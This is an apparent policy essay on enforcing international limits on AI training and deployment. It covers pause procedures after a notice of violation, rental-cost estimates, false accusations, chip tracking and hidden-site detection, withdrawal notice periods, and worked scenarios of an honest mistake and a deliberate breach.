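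The MIRI draft gives the accused state five days to explain itself. A site with about 5,800 H100s, or 2,300 at the higher speed, could finish a forbidden run in that time. Companies already use much larger clusters. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, has been leasing Anthropic a cluster of about 50,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so that cluster could complete eight forbidden runs, one after another, before the explanation was due.

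One run barely over the limit would change little, since DeepSeek-V3 already used about three times as much compute. But 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, and a slow procedure would also miss a run of that size.

### Pausing when the notice arrives

At large sites, the pause has to begin when A gives notice. If A must wait for a finding, B can finish the run while the committee is still reviewing B's answer. Baker and colleagues include precautionary pauses among the ways to handle ambiguous evidence, but only as an emergency measure in extreme cases, because of the cost. But at sites with more than a few thousand chips, almost any credible suspicion of a forbidden run is an emergency.

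A pause need not destroy work, because developers regularly save a run's progress and B can later resume from the last saved point. B could also keep serving customers if inspectors slowed the connections between its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of chips, for example 128 per group, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry text to and from users but not the updates that a large training run must exchange. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

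#### What a pause costs

Rental prices give a rough idea of the loss. In mid-October 2026 the H100's price was $2.74 an hour in an index of completed rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). SpaceX was offering its H200s at about $5 an hour for early 2027.

| Site | Hourly price per chip | One day | Five days |
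|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | $2.74 | $66,000 | $330,000 |
| 10,000 H100s | $2.74 | $660,000 | $3.3 million |
| 50,000 H200s | $5 | $6 million | $30 million |
| 100,000 H100s | $2.74 | $6.6 million | $33 million |

Pausing a big site probably costs more than a rent-based estimate. Musk said in December that rents were rising for large blocks of chips with fast networks and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Rent also excludes what a company loses when a rival launches first.

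#### False notices

A could use this to harass B. Whenever one of B's companies was about to finish a lawful model, A could send a notice and leave that company's chips idle while A's own companies advanced. Twenty pauses a year of five days each would stop a site of 100,000 chips for 100 days and cost about $660 million in rent. B would soon do the same to A's companies.

The agreement could limit the damage from a baseless notice by requiring A to show two independent kinds of evidence, such as power readings and an employee's account. Checking the evidence takes time, so the pause should start at once and end after 24 hours if neutral technicians find the evidence too weak. At a site of 100,000 chips, a baseless notice would then cost B $6.6 million instead of $33 million.

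The agreement could also limit each party to, say, four failed notices a year, and cap the total days for which any site must pause, so that several accusers can't keep it paused by taking turns. But B could wait until A has used up its notices and then cheat. Notices that lead to a finding of violation should therefore not count toward the limit, and A should keep one emergency notice that requires stronger evidence.

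Compensation should be based on a price that neither side controls. In December 2026 S&P Global Energy announced daily assessments of American rental prices for four Nvidia chips, from the H100 to the B300. These could serve as a benchmark, although the parties would need another one for Chinese chips. Compensation alone would not restrain a rich government, which might pay $33 million to delay a rival. The risk of having to pay could also frighten a poor government into ignoring good evidence. A common fund should pay for honest mistakes, and the accuser should pay only if it invented or concealed evidence.

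Between two large AI powers, I think a matching pause would work better than compensation. When A stops 10,000 of B's chips, it must also stop 10,000 comparable chips of its own. A would gain no advantage by making false accusations, and nobody would have to prove A's motives. A small state with few chips could not match a pause, so it would need the fund.

The accused can abuse the thresholds too by committing many small violations that each look ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for this. For example, three unexplained discrepancies in a year could lead to more frequent inspections at B's expense.

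### What inspectors can detect, and how fast

A pause achieves nothing until somebody notices the run. Researchers have proposed several ways to watch known chips:

| Method | What it can show | Speed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Where each chip is, from the factory to the data centre | Continuous for tracked chips | Chips sold before tracking began |
| On-site checks | Whether the declared chips are present and switched off or in use | Immediate with resident inspectors, otherwise as long as it takes to arrange a visit | Undeclared sites |
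| Power and network measurement | How hard the chips are working, and whether they exchange data as in training | Potentially hours | A skilled cheater may disguise the work |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a sample of the work gives the declared results | Days to months, depending on how often the parties report | Both sides must trust the data centre that repeats it |

Chip tracking is feasible because so few companies can make the parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and that three firms produce the fast memory AI chips need.

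Inspectors can combine these methods by accounting for a site's chip-hours. A site of 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day, and a forbidden run needs about 694,000. If inspectors can explain 95 per cent of the site's hours, the unexplained 12,000 a day would take 58 days to add up to a run. At a site of 100,000 chips, the same percentage would leave enough unexplained chip-hours for a run every six days. Inspectors would have to explain 99.5 per cent to get back to 58 days and give the committee more time to work.

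More frequent reporting also speeds up verification, but it costs more. Baker and colleagues estimate that making most methods several times faster raises their cost by about the same factor. On that estimate, moving from weekly to daily checks would cost roughly seven times as much. They add that saving a few hours is of little use if officials take days to deliberate.

Much of the monitoring equipment isn't ready. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around monitoring built into chips or attached to them until research is much further along. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they review need years of development, and suggest giving inspectors more physical access in the meantime. An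 agreement signed soon would have to rely on inspectors living at the largest sites.

#### Hidden sites

Undeclared chips are a much harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, but that would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

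Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, because it needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A 1,000-chip site has coolers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip site fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, the power that about 10,000 H100s use, and missed all four below it. These results apply only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

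Such a site could finish a forbidden run in three days or less, and A might not find the site for years, so shortening the clarification period would not help. Instead, A and B should count and trace their existing chips before the agreement's main benefits begin, and track every new chip from the factory. If tracking works, the search for hidden sites matters mostly at the start, because no new chips can reach them.

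The parties should also count linked sites together. Otherwise, B could split a forbidden run between sites that each look too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out one large run.

### Deployment agreements

Under a deployment agreement, A and B might promise that no company will release a powerful model widely until neutral experts have tested whether it helps people build biological weapons. The rule about deadlines still applies, but the forbidden release may take only minutes, because a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are files that anyone with access can copy.

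A public service is the easiest case because inspectors can use it themselves and the company can switch it off within hours. The company could also restore the last approved version, which would keep the service running for hospitals and other users that depend on it. Inspectors can check which version is running by regenerating a sample of its answers. This works only if the same model gives exactly the same answer to the same input. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to this and a way to remove each. They suggest storing sensitive user data for perhaps only a few days, so a notice should require the company to keep its records until the case is over.

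Use inside a company or ministry is much harder to detect because there is no public service to test. Scher and Thiergart write that monitoring a deployed model requires inspectors to know about every running copy. They suggest securing the weights so well that no copy can leave one data centre, then watching that data centre closely. This could work for a big company with an interest in guarding its model. A ministry that runs a few copies on 100 chips would probably escape notice unless an employee reported it.

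Nobody can recall weights once a company has published them, so a useful rule must apply before release. For example, B might have to give 60 days' notice before publishing and wait while any objection is pending.

| | Public service | Secret internal use | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of violation | Names the service, the model and the missing test | Names the organisation and data centre, with evidence such as a whistleblower's account | Names the files and where they appeared |
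| Immediate step | Switch off the service or restore an approved version | Secure the weights and records, and admit inspectors | Take down the original files, although copies will remain |
| Remedy | Pass the test before reopening | Declare the use, then test the model or stop using it | Stop further releases and help others defend against misuse |
| After withdrawal | The state may reopen the service without the test | The state owes no more access to inspectors | The state may publish weights that it had held back |

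The notice period for withdrawing from a deployment agreement mainly gives the other parties time to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the unreleased model could attack. Members should also avoid sending each other model weights, because a departing state could keep a copy and nobody could prove that it had deleted every one. Letting other members use a model on its owner's computers would be safer.

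A deployment limit expressed as a number of chips would also go out of date quickly. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. By the same estimate, Nvidia's GB300 can run eight times as many agents as the H200. The GB300 achieved about half of the predicted performance in a test with a real model, but even a fourfold gain would make the old limit far too loose.

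### Choosing a notice period for withdrawal

The published drafts propose notice periods of four and twelve months. The right period for a compute agreement depends on how quickly a departing state could break out, how long it takes to secure its chips, and how strongly a long wait would tempt it to cheat instead of withdrawing.

Gan models breakout between two countries, A and B, that have paused AI development with B six months behind. If B secretly restarts on the first day, it takes 12 months to catch up. B learns quickly from A's existing work at first, but this gets harder as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a later attempt goes faster. Catching up takes 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause. Suppose the parties promised to detect any breakout within a year. If B restarted after a one-year pause and A detected it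 ten months later, A would have met the standard, but B would already be ahead.

A slow response also shortens the useful life of the agreement. In Gan's main example, the pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months. That falls to 14.8 months if a country needs one month to restart its own research after an alarm, and to 10.9 if it needs two. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. Computing power in the model also doubles every six months, which is faster than Epoch AI's estimate for peak computing power. But it is hard to dispute that a slow response shortens the agreement's useful life if both sides keep buying chips, so the parties should review their deadlines every year.

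Inspectors could cut the power to a hall and seal it within days, while removing the chips would take longer. Clearing a site of 100,000 chips would take 50 days if workers can pack 250 eight-chip servers a day. Sealing is enough for the notice period and is easier to reverse. But such a site would lose about $1.2 billion in rent over six months under seal, so B might cheat rather than leave the agreement. B should therefore be able to keep a site running on lawful work if it lets inspectors stay there.

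A shorter notice period also lowers the required chance of detection. In the invented model of cheating and leaving, the monthly chance of catching a cheater had to be one in six with twelve months' notice, but only about one in nine with six months' notice.

I would choose a notice period of six months, with inspectors at every large site until the last day. If the parties cannot yet account for most of their chips, three or four months would be safer. The period should shrink to two months if neutral technicians confirm that a country outside the agreement is building a site large enough to threaten the members. In a two-party agreement, both parties would be released on the same day, so a party that complied until then would get no head start.

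In Gan's example, after two years B could start cheating on the day it gave notice and catch up before the six-month notice period ended. A longer notice period would only give B more time to cheat. The parties would do better to spend their money on more frequent inspections.

### A sample procedure

The parties first need different rules for different sites. These use the faster training times, to be safe:

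| Chips at one site or linked sites | How the parties check | Why the times work |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | Weekly reports | 7 days to detect a run and 14 to respond make 21, against 23 for the run |
| 500 to 10,000 | Daily power and network checks, with a pause within two hours of notice | At most 26 hours plus the time to send the notice, against 28 for the run |
| Above 10,000 | Approval before every large run, and resident inspectors who can stop it | A notice would arrive too late |

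At a medium-sized site, a dispute would then go through these steps:

| Time after notice | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A sends B and the neutral technicians a notice naming the obligation, site, evidence and remedy |
| 2 hours | B saves its work, pauses training at the site and keeps all records; A pauses as many of its own chips |
| 24 hours | The technicians end the pause if the evidence is too weak |
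| 48 hours | B answers in writing and admits inspectors |
| Day 5 | The technicians report the facts, and the pause ends if they find no violation |
| Day 7 | A committee of the parties meets in private |
| Day 14 | The committee's time ends, and A may suspend matching obligations if the technicians found a violation |
| Day 30 | If B has not complied, a penalty that the parties agreed in advance takes effect |

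In a deployment case, B would restore the last approved version of the model within the same two hours.

#### An honest mistake

On the morning of 4 March, the daily check shows that a site in B with 8,000 H100s used far more power overnight than its declared work explains. The traffic between its chips also looks like training. A sends a notice at 10 a.m., and both sides pause 8,000 chips by noon. The next morning the technicians accept the evidence.

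On 6 March, B explains that a university was running a climate simulation and that an engineer had reported it under the wrong site. Inspectors enter and repeat a sample of the simulation in a data centre that both sides trust. The results and the power use match. The technicians report this on 7 March, and work resumes at noon.

The three-day pause has cost B about $1.6 million in rent. B gets no compensation, because its own error caused the alarm, and the notice does not count towards A's yearly limit. Baker and colleagues see some benefit in such costs because they give a party a reason to keep careful records.

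#### A deliberate breach

Now suppose B really is training a forbidden model, and the run began on the evening of 3 March. A sends the same notice on the same evidence. B says it has paused, but the power readings do not fall. On 6 March B tells the story about the climate simulation and refuses to let inspectors into one of the halls.

The run passes the limit on 7 March. A could have prevented this only if neutral technicians had been able to cut the site's power, and B might not have agreed to that when it signed. On 9 March the technicians report that B never paused and that it denied access, each of which is a separate violation. B disputes the report in the committee on 11 March but cannot stop the technicians from sending it to both governments.

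On 18 March A stops sending B data about its own sites and resumes an equal amount of training. It says it will end both measures when B shuts down the run, deletes the model and accepts resident inspectors at all B's large sites for six months. A asks for the inspectors because it cannot confirm that B has deleted every copy. B refuses, and on 3 April the chip manufacturers stop deliveries to B under the agreed penalty.

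A could also give notice of withdrawal that day, which would end the agreement on 3 October. It decides to stay because B still admits inspectors to its other sites, and without the agreement B could train whatever it liked.
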